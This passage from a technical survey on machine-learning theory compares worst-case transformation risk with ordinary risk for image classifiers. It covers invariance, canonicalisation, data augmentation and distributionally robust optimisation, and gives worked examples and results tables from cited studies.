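| Tilted left only | 4 |
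| Tilted right only | 5 |
| Nowhere | 86 |

It gets 4 + 1 = 5 images wrong upright, 4 + 4 = 8 tilted left and 4 + 5 = 9 tilted right. It gets 14 wrong in at least one position. The four risks are:

- **Ordinary risk:** 5%.
- **Average transformation risk:** (5 + 8 + 9)/3, or about 7.3%.
- **Fixed-transformation risk:** 9%, from tilting every image right.
- **Worst-case risk:** 14%.

Worst-case risk exceeds ordinary risk by 9 points because the classifier reads nine images correctly upright but misreads them at some tilt. Suppose it gives the same wrong answer in all three positions on each of the four images it always gets wrong. Its prediction is then unstable on ten images, those nine and the one it gets wrong only when upright. So S(h) is 10%, and R(h) + S(h) is 15%. This is one point above the worst-case risk of 14%, because the image that is wrong only when upright counts in both R(h)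 and S(h).

The three error counts 5, 8 and 9 don't determine the worst-case risk R_A(h), which could be any whole percentage from 9% to 22%. It is 9% if every image that is wrong upright or tilted left is also wrong tilted right, because then only nine images are vulnerable. It is 22% if no image is wrong in more than one position, because then 5 + 8 + 9 = 22 images are vulnerable. Readers therefore can't compute worst-case error from a report that lists only the accuracy for each angle, even if whoever wrote it had the predictions needed to do so.

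### What the bound licenses

A proof that R_A(h) is at most 14% also proves that R(h) is at most 14%. Wang and colleagues note the inequality in the 2020 version of their paper and then analyse only worst-case risk, because any guarantee they derive for it from a finite training sample also holds for ordinary risk.

The bound is often a poor way to estimate R(h), though. With a labelled test set, ordinary risk can be estimated directly using one classification per image. In the worked case, the direct estimate is 5%, whereas the bound only gives an upper limit of 14%. The bound is useful mainly when someone wants the worst-case guarantee anyway, because that guarantee also limits ordinary risk.

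Fixed-transformation risk gives a tighter bound. When the identity is in A, R(h) is one of the error rates r(a), so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is 9% in the worked case. The guarantees that Montasser and colleagues prove for fixed-transformation risk then also cover ordinary risk. Average transformation risk isn't an upper bound on ordinary risk, even when the identity is in A. The ImageNet network, for example, erred on 34.0% of unaltered images but only 31.4% of randomly transformed ones.

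### What it does not license

A high worst-case risk does not imply a high ordinary risk. The standard CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues had a worst-case error of at least 97% but misclassified 7.4% of unaltered images.

In some settings, no classifier with a small ordinary error can avoid a gap of this size. Diochnos and colleagues consider strings of random bits, any rule for the correct labels, and any classifier with an ordinary error of 1%. With 10,000 bits, an adversary who may change about 117 of them can raise the error to 50%, and one who may change about 234 can raise it to 99%. They count an error only when the classifier's answer differs from the correct label of the altered string. Images are not random bit strings, and the authors caution that their result does not cover practical data.

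The inequality also doesn't imply that the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk has the lowest ordinary risk. Zhang and colleagues give an example with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Stripes of width ε divide this interval, and the correct label alternates between −1 and +1 from one stripe to the next. The adversary can move an input by up to ε, so it can move any input into a neighbouring stripe.

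| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label for every stripe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The classifier that always answers +1 has the lowest possible worst-case error but is no better than a coin toss on unaltered inputs. This example depends on an adversary who can change an input's correct label. If all transformations preserve labels and each input has one correct label, the true labelling rule minimises both worst-case and ordinary error, since both are zero.

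But if the true rule is outside the hypothesis class, or training doesn't find it, classifiers can still rank differently under the two risks. Engstrom and colleagues' standard ImageNet network had an ordinary error of 24.0% and a worst-case error of 68.6%, while their network trained on random rotations and shifts had errors of 34.0% and 67.1%. Choosing by worst-case error would favour the second network, which is 1.5 points better on that measure but ten points worse on ordinary error.

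Lowering ordinary error does not reliably lower worst-case error. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* compares three kinds of augmentation on CIFAR-10 against an adversary who makes small pixel changes. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, reduced ordinary error but produced the models with the highest risk under attack.

If one classifier's worst-case risk is below another's ordinary risk, the first also has the lower ordinary risk, because its ordinary risk is no higher than its worst-case risk.

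### Larger families give looser bounds

Adding transformations to A gives the adversary more options and takes none away. R_A(h) can then only rise or stay the same, while R(h) does not change, so the gap can only widen. Engstrom and colleagues measured this for their standard networks by searching over shifts alone, rotations alone and combinations of the two:

| Family | MNIST error | CIFAR-10 error | ImageNet error |
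|---|---|---|---|
| Identity only | 0.7% | 7.4% | 24.0% |
| Shifts | 10.2% | 33.8% | 39.6% |
| Rotations | 29.0% | 75.3% | 55.0% |
| Shifts and rotations combined | 74.0% | 97.2% | 68.6% |

An adversary who can combine two kinds of transformation can cause many more errors than one who must choose between them. On MNIST, an adversary who could shift or rotate each digit, but not both, could cause errors on at most 10.2 + 29.0 − 0.7 = 38.5% of the digits. (We subtract 0.7 because both error rates include the digits that are misclassified without any change.) A search over combined shifts and rotations found errors on 74.0% of the digits, so the adversary needed both transformations for at least 35% of them.

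Adding more intermediate transformations within a range may have a much smaller effect. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that, in the experiments that used it, a finer grid of 7,500 rotations and shifts gave only slightly lower accuracy than a coarser grid.

If A contains every function from inputs to inputs, any classifier that gives at least two different answers has a worst-case risk of 1, because the adversary can always replace x with an input that gets an answer other than y. The bound is then valid but uninformative. For a constant classifier, R_A(h) equals R(h) whatever A contains. If A contains only the identity, the bound is exact for every classifier, but R_A(h) does not measure error on transformed inputs.

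The width of the family should therefore match the conditions the classifier has to withstand. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tests a vision system with camera rolls of up to 2 degrees either way, to represent standard aircraft turbulence. It then widens the range in steps to 30 degrees, the physical limit of evasive manoeuvres. Each range contains the narrower ones, so the true worst-case survival rate can't rise as the range grows. A gradient-based attack missed harmful rotations that a search of the whole range found, as in the tests by Engstrom and colleagues.

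## How does worst-case error relate to invariance?

An *invariant* classifier gives x and a(x) the same answer for every a in A. Its answers to the different versions of an example are then all right or all wrong, so

max over a in A of 1[h(a(x)) ≠ y] = 1[h(x) ≠ y],

and taking expectations gives R_A(h) = R(h). Each error rate r(a) equals R(h) too, so the average and fixed-transformation risks also have this value. The argument works for noisy labels, for transformations that change labels and for families without the identity. It needs h(a(x)) = h(x) only for inputs x that D produces.

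Invariance makes the risks equal but not necessarily small. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer is invariant but can have high error. Invariance can also force errors if the transformations change labels. In the earlier example where every 9 is an upside-down 6, a classifier invariant under half turns must give each 6 and the matching 9 the same answer, so it errs at least half the time.

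The converse is false, because R_A(h) can equal R(h) even when predictions vary on inputs that h gets wrong, like the earlier horse labelled "cat" when upright and "dog" when tilted. With only two labels, the converse holds under further conditions. Suppose A is a finite group that preserves labels, and whenever D gives positive probability to an input, it also gives positive probability to every member of that input's orbit. If R_A(h) = R(h), then h must be right on all of each such orbit or wrong on all of it, since otherwise the adversary could turn a correct answer into an error. With two labels there is only one wrong answer, so h is constant on the orbit either way. If D produces only upright images, this argument fails, because h could be wrong on an upright image and right on its tilted copies, and R_A(h) could still equal R(h).

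### Whole orbits and their representatives

When A is a group, the adversary can move x to any point in its orbit and nowhere else. R_A(h) is therefore the probability that h predicts a label other than y somewhere on that orbit. If an orbit consists of 24 equally likely rotations of a digit and h misclassifies one of them, the orbit contributes 1/24 of its probability to R(h) but all of it to R_A(h).

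Any classifier h can be made invariant under a group by replacing each input x with a fixed representative c(x) of its orbit before applying h. For photographs and their mirror images, c(x) could be the version whose left half is brighter. Since x and a(x) have the same representative, the new classifier gives them the same answer. Its worst-case and ordinary risks therefore both equal P(h(c(x)) ≠ y). This is at most R_A(h), because c(x) is one of the points the adversary could have chosen.

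So this step, called *canonicalisation*, never raises worst-case risk, but it can raise ordinary risk. The earlier classifier, which answers "cat" when a cat faces left and "dog" when it faces right, has an ordinary risk of 1/2 and a worst-case risk of 1. Canonicalising its inputs makes both risks 0 if the representative always faces left, or 1 if it always faces right.

A majority vote over the orbit depends less on one arbitrary choice than canonicalisation does. The vote can be wrong only if h is wrong on at least half of the orbit, so its risk is at most twice the average transformation risk under uniform draws. In the earlier example where h errs at one of k equally spaced points on a circle, the vote is always right if k is at least 3, although R_A(h) is 1. But the vote requires one classification per group member, while canonicalisation requires only one. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka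 (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, mention canonicalisation as an alternative to augmentation and caution that methods of this kind often need careful design or further computational assumptions.

When A is not a group, requiring invariance on every possible image can also force invariance to transformations outside A. For example, if a classifier gives the same answer to x and x turned by 15 degrees for every image x, then repeating the turn twelve times shows that it also gives the same answer to x and x upside down. It therefore cannot tell a 6 from a 9, even though A contains only a small turn. Requiring h(a(x)) = h(x) only for inputs x that D produces avoids this problem. If these inputs are all upright, h can ignore tilts of up to 60 degrees and still distinguish an upside-down 6 from an upright one.

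### Equal predictions, equal representations, equal distributions

The definition above concerns *predictions*. A neural network first computes a score for each category, called a *logit*, and then predicts the category with the highest score. Researchers often call a network invariant only if its *representations*, meaning its logits or the values in an earlier layer, are the same for x and a(x). Equal representations imply equal predictions, but a network can also make the same prediction from different representations. For example, it may be 99% confident that an upright photograph shows a cat and 60% confident when the photograph is tilted.

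A weaker property compares only the *distributions* of outputs over the whole population. Wang and colleagues measure it with

I = sup over a₁, a₂ in A of W(Q_{a₁}, Q_{a₂}).

Here Q_a is the distribution of the network's output on a(x) when x is drawn from D. They suggest using the Wasserstein distance for W, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A value of 0 is meant to indicate perfect invariance.

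In the two-photograph example, the network classifies one photograph as "cat" and the other as "dog". Flipping both images swaps the predictions, so half the outputs are still "cat" and half "dog". Therefore I = 0, even though every prediction changes and the worst-case risk is 1.

The same problem arises whenever every a in A leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. The outputs on x and on a(x) then have the same distribution for any network, so I is 0 even for an untrained one. Chen and colleagues make this assumption about the inputs in their main theory of augmentation. I can also be positive when all predictions are equal, because a change in confidence changes the distribution of outputs.

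Wang and colleagues close the gap with an assumption they call *efficiency*. It requires the network's output on a(x) to be at least as close to its output on x as to its output on any other original image in the sample. They measure closeness by the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. For two samples of equal size, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing one sample's outputs with the other's. Under efficiency, pairing each image's output with its transformed copy's output gives this minimum. The Wasserstein distance is then the average distance between these paired outputs, so it is 0 only if every image in the sample has the same output as its copy.

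The two-photograph classifier violates efficiency because it gives the same output for the flipped left-facing cat as for the other photograph. But efficiency is an assumption about the trained network as well as the transformations. A good classifier gives similar outputs for all photographs of cats, so its output for one photograph may easily be closer to its output for another cat than to its output for the photograph's own transformed copy.

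### Robust accuracy and invariance in experiments

Wang and colleagues tested how invariance relates to robust accuracy on the texture, rotation and contrast families. They trained LeNet on MNIST and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with three random seeds for each setting. They trained the augmented networks on the original images and on images changed by one extreme transformation, such as the 60-degree turn or the photographic negative. They tested with every transformation in the family.

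Some networks trained with augmentation alone. Others also trained with an *alignment penalty*, an extra term in the loss that grows with the difference between the logits for an image and those for its transformed copy. The six penalties included the ℓ1 distance, the squared ℓ2 distance (the sum of squared differences) and one based on cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the two lists of logits.

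Because I has no upper limit, Wang and colleagues replaced it with a score between 0 and 1. For a family of t transformations, they apply each one to every test image in a category and pool the results. For each image in the pool, they find the t images with the nearest outputs and record the share that are versions of the same original. The score is the average of these shares over images and categories. Each image counts as its own nearest neighbour, so the lowest possible score is normally 1/t, which is 20% for texture and rotation and about 17% for contrast.

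The table gives robust accuracy first and the invariance score second, both in percent.

| Data and family | No augmentation | Augmentation only | With squared ℓ2 penalty | With cosine penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, texture | 98.3 / 92.4 | 99.0 / 99.2 | 99.0 / 100 | 99.1 / 99.0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 28.9 / 20.6 | 93.6 / 58.3 | 95.1 / 65.4 | 93.5 / 29.1 |
| MNIST, contrast | 26.0 / 20.7 | 95.4 / 37.5 | 97.4 / 41.3 | 97.9 / 26.3 |
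| CIFAR-10, texture | 38.3 / 44.7 | 76.5 / 94.1 | 79.4 / 100 | 76.8 / 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 15.3 / 47.3 | 49.0 / 54.6 | 51.1 / 55.2 | 47.0 / 55.7 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 54.5 / 53.1 | 77.7 / 67.5 | 83.4 / 71.3 | 80.7 / 53.6 |

High robust accuracy often came with a low invariance score. On MNIST with contrast changes, the cosine penalty gave the highest robust accuracy, 97.9%, but an invariance score of only 26.3%. This means that, on average, fewer than one (about 0.6) of an image's five other versions was among its nearest neighbours. The two measures could also move in opposite directions. On CIFAR-10 with rotations, augmentation with the ℓ1 penalty raised robust accuracy from 15.3% to 50.7%, while the invariance score fell from 47.3% to 40.7%.

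A perfect score doesn't guarantee equal predictions either. With the squared ℓ2 penalty on CIFAR-10 textures, the score was 100%, but ordinary accuracy was 82.0% and robust accuracy was 79.4%. The two accuracies would have been equal if all predictions had been invariant. By the gap formula, some change of texture made a correct prediction wrong on 2.6% of the images. This is possible because an image and its copies can have very similar outputs and still lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

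The low scores probably have a cause that doesn't harm classification. If all dimmed 7s produce similar outputs, the nearest neighbours of a dimmed 7 will be other dimmed 7s rather than its own bright version, though the network may still classify them all as 7. The cosine penalty may encourage this because it ignores the length of the logit vector, and multiplying every logit by the same positive number never changes which one is largest. In the extreme case, a network could give the same output for every version of every 7. Its representations would be perfectly invariant, but all the distances between them would be zero, so the nearest neighbours would be arbitrary and the score could be close to its minimum.

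Wang and colleagues also chose each penalty's strength to maximise robust accuracy, and a different strength might have given a higher invariance score. Both networks are small by current standards and the paper is from 2022, so the results show that the two measures can diverge, but not by how much in current image models. Wang and colleagues recommend the squared ℓ2 penalty because it did well on both measures in most of their tests.

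### When the best classifier is invariant

For R_A(h), equal predictions across an orbit matter more than a high invariance score. If A is a group and any classifier is allowed, only classifiers with invariant predictions can minimize worst-case risk, except on a set of orbits with probability zero. If h gives two different answers on an orbit, at least one must be wrong, so the adversary can always cause an error there. A classifier that predicts the orbit's most common label throughout is right at least some of the time, so switching to it lowers worst-case risk.

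*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* proves a related theorem for other loss functions and for the logits of a network. The paper divides the images that D produces into disjoint *transformation sets*, each containing versions of one image that differ by small rotations and shifts. A function f is invariant if it gives the same logits for all images in each set. The theorem uses a penalty that is zero exactly when f is invariant, such as the largest squared distance between f(x) and f(x′) over all x′ in the transformation set of x.

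Suppose that f may be any function from a class that contains all invariant functions. The theorem then states that minimising the *ordinary* expected loss, subject to the penalty being zero, also minimises the worst-case expected loss. The proof has two steps:

1. If f gives several outputs on a transformation set, replacing them all with the one that has the lowest expected loss never raises the worst-case loss. Some invariant function therefore attains the minimum.
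2. For invariant functions the ordinary and worst-case losses are equal, so the invariant function with the lowest ordinary loss also has the lowest worst-case loss.

The theorem's further claim, that every minimiser of the worst-case loss is invariant, holds only if the loss has no ties. Some losses are zero for every sufficiently confident correct answer. With such a loss, a function could give x and a(x) different logits and still have a worst-case loss of zero, as long as both answers were correct and confident enough.

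The theorem applies to minimising the true expected loss, not the loss on a finite sample, and training in practice can't force the penalty to be exactly zero. The paper's experiments therefore add the penalty to the training loss with an adjustable weight.

According to a second theorem, a minimiser of the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss if the label has the same distribution at every point of a transformation set. For 0-1 loss, this is because the best answer is the same at every point of the set, so a classifier can give a single answer there without increasing its ordinary error. The condition fails for half turns of 6s and 9s, where the best invariant classifier has an error of 1/2 and the best unrestricted one makes no errors.

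The condition also fails in the earlier example from Zhang and colleagues, where narrow stripes with alternating labels divide an interval and the adversary can move each input into a neighbouring stripe. The perturbation sets overlap, so they don't divide the inputs into separate groups. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout each perturbation set must give one answer along the entire interval, by the same chain of small steps that made a 6 indistinguishable from a 9.

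### What invariance saves in training data

Invariance can also lower ordinary risk when training data are limited. Chen and colleagues explain this by averaging. Assume that a(x) with its label has the same distribution as x with its label, for every a in a group. For a fixed classifier, let the *orbit-averaged loss* of an example be its mean loss over all the transformations. Its expectation is still the ordinary risk, but its variance is usually smaller:

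variance of the loss = variance of the orbit-averaged loss + expected variance within an orbit.

For example, suppose a classifier misclassifies every image at exactly one of its four quarter turns, and all four positions are equally likely. The 0-1 loss on a random example has mean 1/4 and variance 3/16, so the error rate on 100 examples has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points. The orbit-averaged loss is exactly 1/4 on every example, so a single example gives the true risk.

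An invariant classifier has the same loss throughout each orbit, so averaging the loss over orbits doesn't change its training error. Augmentation helps because it corrects the training error of classifiers that are not invariant, some of which have a low error only because the training images happened to be in favourable positions. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging reduces the Rademacher complexity of the losses, a measure of how closely a class of functions can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a smaller upper bound on the generalisation gap.

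Averaging introduces a bias if the transformed data have only approximately the same distribution as the original data, and Chen and colleagues conclude that augmentation may then do more harm than good. *The geometry of invariant learning* finds a similar trade-off by bounding the generalisation gap in terms of the largest distance a transformation can move an input. Small movements have little regularising effect, but large ones make the training data unlike the data the classifier will be used on.

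Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, drop the assumption about distributions. Natural images may all be upright. Shao and colleagues require only that some rule which is constant on each orbit labels all the natural data correctly. They then define two variants of the VC dimension for a hypothesis class H and a group:

- The *VC dimension across orbits* is the largest number of inputs, all from different orbits, that H can label in every possible way.
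- The *VC dimension of orbits* is defined in the same way, except that each labelling must come from a member of H that is constant on the orbits of those inputs.

The second is never larger than the first, and the first is never larger than the ordinary VC dimension. Shao and colleagues give examples in which they are far apart:

| Hypothesis class and group | VC dimension | Across orbits | Of orbits |
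|---|---|---|---|
| All labellings of a circle, under all rotations | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| All labellings of k images in n rotated positions | nk | k | k |
| The same images, but each upright image and its upside-down copy always get different labels | (n − 1)k | k | 0 |

Suppose first that H contains a classifier that labels all natural data and their transformed copies correctly. Training on all transformed copies then reaches an ordinary risk of ε with a number of examples proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to the dimension across orbits divided by ε. Shao and colleagues prove that for every H there is a group for which the dimension across orbits is at most 5, but any learner that doesn't know the group needs a number of examples proportional to the ordinary VC dimension.

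The best possible method needs a number of examples proportional only to the dimension *of* orbits, and augmentation can need far more. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 20 and their negatives, and the group flips signs. Every member of H labels exactly ten of the positive numbers 1 and everything else 0. D is uniform over the ten positive numbers that the true classifier labels 0. Since every member of H labels all negative numbers 0, it can be constant on {7, −7} only by labelling both 0. A learner that uses this fact can answer 0 for every test input without seeing any data.

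A *proper* learner, which must output a member of H, can't do this. After seeing five different inputs, all with label 0, it must assign label 1 to ten of the other 15 positive numbers. Five of those 15 can occur under D, but the learner cannot determine which. Whichever ten it picks, it mislabels on average two thirds of those five, or about 3.3 of the ten inputs that can occur, so its expected error is one third.

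Augmentation doesn't help here, because it only adds the negatives of the five numbers already seen. Shao and colleagues' optimal method is an *improper* learner, which may output a function outside H. For each test input, it considers only labels that some member of H could give to the whole orbit.

Augmentation can even do harm if H contains a perfect classifier for the natural data but none that also handles the transformed copies. Suppose land birds always appear in front of land and water birds in front of water, and the transformation swaps the background. H contains only two rules, "water background means water bird" and the reverse. One natural photograph is enough to choose the right rule. After augmentation, every bird appears in front of both backgrounds with the same label, so a learner that can't tell originals from copies can't choose between the rules.

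The harm in this example is only to ordinary risk. The correct background rule has an ordinary risk of 0 but a worst-case risk of 1, because swapping the background always makes it misclassify the input. The other rule in H also has a worst-case risk of 1.

### How many transformations augmentation needs

A group can be far too large for training on every transformed copy. Flipping the signs of 30 coordinates independently, for example, gives more than a billion transformations. Tahmasebi and colleagues ask how many randomly chosen ones are enough. They study estimators that fit a function from a linear space of dimension r, in which the invariant functions form a subspace of dimension r_inv. With n examples and s random transformations, the expected squared error, measured from the best invariant function in the space, is at most a constant times

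r_inv/n + r/(ns).

The first term is the error rate of full augmentation, and the second is the extra error from using only part of the group. Once s reaches about r/r_inv, the second term is no larger than the first, and further transformations barely help. If r is 1,000 and r_inv is 10, about 100 random transformations are enough, however large the group is. Reusing one set of random transformations for every learning problem in the space requires only a logarithmic factor more transformations.

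For two-label classification, with labels coded as −1 and +1, a classifier can estimate the expected label and predict the sign of the estimate. Its ordinary risk then exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at most the square root of the estimate's mean squared error, so the same number of transformations is enough.

Exact invariance takes many more transformations. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that it requires every transformation in a finite group whenever the function space is rich enough. For the estimators they study, augmenting the data has the same effect as averaging the fitted function over the chosen transformations. For example, a function on the 24 rotations of one picture might be 1 on the upright version and 0 on the others. Averaging over only some of the rotations gives a positive value at the positions they reach and 0 elsewhere, so the result is constant only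 if the average includes all 24.

Less expressive function spaces can need far fewer transformations. If every function has the form a + b cos θ + c sin θ, where θ is the angle of the picture, averaging over rotations by 0 and 180 degrees cancels the last two terms and leaves the constant a. Weighting the transformations unequally can also reduce the number needed.

Approximate invariance, unlike exact invariance, can leave worst-case risk far above ordinary risk. The bound above limits only the average error over inputs, and even when that average is small, an adversary may be able to transform every input into one that is misclassified. For example, the classifier that errs on 1% of a circle has a worst-case risk of 100% under rotation. Partial augmentation can therefore give the full statistical benefit for ordinary risk without making R_A(h) close to R(h). The impossibility result applies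 only to augmentation that leaves the learning method unchanged. If a representative of each orbit is easy to compute, canonicalisation gives exact invariance while classifying each input only once.

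## How does worst-case error relate to distributional robustness?

The adversary in R_A(h) alters inputs one at a time, while the distribution D that produces them stays fixed. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) lets the adversary choose the distribution instead. The designer fixes an *ambiguity set* 𝒬, the set of distributions the classifier might face, and looks for the classifier whose largest expected loss over that set is smallest:

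minimise over h in H: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss of h].

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, trace DRO to work by Scarf and colleagues in 1957. With 0-1 loss, the expected loss under Q is R_Q(h), the ordinary risk h would have if Q replaced D. If 𝒬 contains only D, DRO is ordinary risk minimisation. If 𝒬 contains the distributions that an adversary can make from D by transforming inputs, the largest ordinary risk over 𝒬 equals R_A(h).

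### The worst distribution

Let a *moving rule* T be a function that takes an example (x, y) and returns a(x) for some a in A. The choice of a may depend on both x and y. If we draw examples from D and apply T to each, the pairs (T(x, y), y) have a new distribution, D_T. The labels travel with the inputs unchanged. Let 𝒬_A be the set of all distributions D_T. Then

R_A(h) = max over Q in 𝒬_A of R_Q(h).

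The proof for a finite family A = {a₁, …, aₖ} has three steps:

1. Drawing from D_T means drawing from D and then moving the input, so the ordinary risk of h under D_T is E[1[h(T(x, y)) ≠ y]].
2. T(x, y) is one of the points a(x), so the loss on each example is at most the largest loss over A. Taking expectations, no moving rule gives a risk above R_A(h).
3. Let T* apply the first transformation on the list that makes h err, or a₁ if none does. Its loss on every example equals the largest loss over A, so its risk is R_A(h).

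An adversary gains nothing by choosing the transformation at random each time the same example comes up, because an average of losses can't exceed the largest of them. The proof does not require A to contain the identity or to preserve labels.

In the earlier example with two photographs of a cat, the classifier errs only on the right-facing one. T* turns the left-facing photograph into the right-facing one, so D_T* puts all its probability on the right-facing photograph, with the label "cat", and the classifier's ordinary risk on D_T* is 1. For a classifier that errs only on the left-facing photograph, the worst distribution instead puts all its probability on that photograph.

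If A is a finite group and the adversary may randomise, the ambiguity set contains exactly the distributions that give each combination of orbit and label the same probability as D does. The adversary can move probability only within an orbit, so R_A(h) doesn't depend on how common each angle is in D. A bound on R_A(h) therefore also covers a population whose pictures are mostly tilted, but not one in which cats are twice as common.

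Tu, Zhang and Tao (2019) state the identity as a lemma in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, and Wang and colleagues rely on it in their analysis. In the lemma, the adversary may add any vector from a fixed set B to x. A map T_h sends (x, y) to (x*, y), where x* is the permitted point with the highest loss. The worst-case risk of h under the original distribution P then equals its ordinary risk under P′, the distribution obtained by applying T_h to P. The lemma doesn't cover rotations, because a rotation adds a different vector to each image, but its proof works for any perturbation set.

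P′ depends on h, as the two cat classifiers show. Standard learning theory assumes one fixed distribution, so it can't be applied directly to P′. Tu and colleagues prove that the distance between P′ and P is never more than the length of the longest vector in B. They then bound the largest risk over all distributions within that distance of P, which include P′ for every h.

### Choosing the worst transformation measurably

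With infinitely many transformations, there may be no first one on the list that causes an error. One can still pick a harmful transformation for each example separately, but the resulting rule T* might not be a measurable function, and D_T* would then be undefined. As Liu, Khan and colleagues (2025) explain in *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems*, the adversary must choose a whole measurable function for a general distribution, but only n altered points for a dataset of n points.

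*Measurable selection* theorems give conditions under which such a function exists. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) uses one by Kuratowski and Ryll-Nardzewski. Roughly, it requires the set of acceptable choices for each example to be closed and non-empty, and to vary measurably with the example. Here, the acceptable choices for a vulnerable example are the points of U(x) that h misclassifies. This set is closed if both U(x) and the set of inputs that h labels differently from y are closed.

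For an adversary who can move inputs by up to ε, Pydi and Jog prove that, under suitable conditions, a measurable rule can move every point within ε of the error region into that region without moving any point farther than ε, so the worst distribution exists. If no measurable rule succeeds on every vulnerable example, but rules can succeed on all but an arbitrarily small share of them, the identity still holds with a supremum in place of the maximum.

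### Norm balls and free moves

When U(x) is the ball of radius ε around x, the ambiguity set is also a ball, in a suitable distance between distributions. A *transport plan* from P to Q specifies how to move probability so that P becomes Q. The *infinity-Wasserstein distance* W_∞ is the length of the farthest move, under the plan that makes this length smallest. The Wasserstein distance used earlier averages the moves instead. The adversary can therefore reach the distributions within W_∞ distance ε of D, provided that only plans that leave labels unchanged are allowed.

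Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves the matching identity for a finite dataset. The largest expected loss over all distributions within W_∞ distance ρ of the data equals the average, over data points, of the largest loss in the ball of radius ρ around each point. The proof splits any such distribution into one part for each data point. Each part lies inside that point's ball, so its average loss can't exceed the largest loss in the ball. Moving every data point to where the loss in its ball is largest attains the bound. Peyré assumes that the balls are compact and the loss is upper semi-continuous, so that this largest loss is attained. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) also gives a version of the identity, and notes that researchers commonly use the average of these largest losses to train networks against adversarial examples.

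Rotations and contrast changes don't correspond to balls in any convenient distance, but a *transport cost* can describe them. Let moving (x, y) to (x′, y′) cost 0 if y′ = y and x′ = a(x) for some a in A, and let every other move have infinite cost. Any finite bound on the transport cost then allows the same moves, which are those inside the perturbation sets. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) uses this kind of cost for norm balls. The cost need not be symmetric. For example, removing the fine texture of a photograph can have cost 0 while restoring it has infinite cost.

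A general duality theorem leads to the same identity. For a cost c and a budget r > 0, Birrell and Shen give the largest expected loss as

min over λ > 0 of { λr + E[ max over z′ of (loss at z′ − λ·c(z, z′)) ] },

where z = (x, y) and "min" and "max" stand for infimum and supremum. With free and forbidden moves, the inner maximum is the largest loss over A, whatever λ is. The expectation is therefore R_A(h), and letting λ shrink towards zero removes the remaining term. This theorem requires c(z, z) = 0, which holds when A contains the identity. The direct proof does not need that condition.

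### A budget shared across inputs

Most work on Wasserstein DRO uses distances of finite order p. W_p is the smallest value of (E[d(x, x′)^p])^(1/p) over all transport plans, where d is the distance between inputs. The radius then limits an average over the whole population, so the adversary can move some inputs further by moving others less. With p = 1 and a radius of 0.1, it can move every input by 0.1, or move a tenth of them by 1 and leave the rest unchanged. The W_∞ set of the same radius allows only the first.

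Since an average can't exceed a maximum, every distribution in the W_∞ ball also lies in the W_p ball of the same radius. The largest risk over the W_p ball is therefore at least R_A(h) for the norm ball, so *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) calls the usual form of Wasserstein robustness a stronger notion than adversarial robustness. The difference can be large. Suppose every input is correctly classified and lies at distance exactly 1 from the nearest misclassified point. An adversary who can move each input by up to 0.1 causes no errors, but one who can move inputs by 0.1 on average can move a tenth of them a distance of 1, which produces an error rate of 10%.

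There is a bound in the other direction. Suppose a shift has W₁ size μ, and let A be the family of moves of length at most s. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves that the risk after the shift is at most

R_A(h) + μ/s.

If the average move is μ, then for any s, at most a fraction μ/s of the probability can move farther than s, and the worst-case risk over moves of up to s bounds the error from the rest. In the example above, any s just below 1 gives a bound just above 10%, which is essentially exact.

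Stefansson and colleagues show how an adversary spends a shared budget in linear regression with squared error. For coefficients β and a radius δ, the adversary increases the size of the i-th residual (the difference between prediction and observation) by tᵢ‖β‖, where ‖β‖ is the most that a unit change in the input can alter the prediction. The amounts tᵢ must satisfy

(t₁^p + … + tₙ^p)/n ≤ δ^p.

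For p = ∞, no tᵢ may exceed δ, so the adversary moves every sample by δ. Suppose two samples have residuals 1 and 3, and δ and ‖β‖ are both 1. With p = ∞, the residuals become 2 and 4, and the mean squared error is 10. With p = 2, the adversary moves the first sample by about 0.45 and the second by about 1.34, because enlarging a residual that is already large adds more to the squared error. The mean squared error is then about 10.5. For p below 2, the worst-case error is infinite (unless β is zero), because the loss grows as the square of the distance moved, while the constraint limits only the average of its pth power.

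Instead of imposing a budget, one can charge the adversary for each move. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the loss at a data point z₀ by

max over z of { loss at z − γ·c(z, z₀) },

where γ is the price per unit of cost. They set the cost of changing a label to infinity. With 0-1 loss, an input that h already misclassifies counts as 1. A correctly classified input counts as 1 − γ·c or 0, whichever is larger, where c is the cost of reaching the nearest error. If γ is 2, an input whose nearest error costs 0.1 counts as 0.8, and one whose nearest error costs 0.5 or more counts as 0. In R_A(h), by contrast, every input with an error inside its perturbation set counts fully, however near or far the error is.

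Sinha and colleagues chose the penalised form because it can make the search for a harmful input tractable. If the loss is smooth in the input and γ is large enough, subtracting a squared-distance penalty leaves a function with a single peak, so a gradient search finds the worst point. A large γ corresponds to a small budget, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate robustness. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a search over rotation angles and shifts, where Engstrom and colleagues found many separate peaks.

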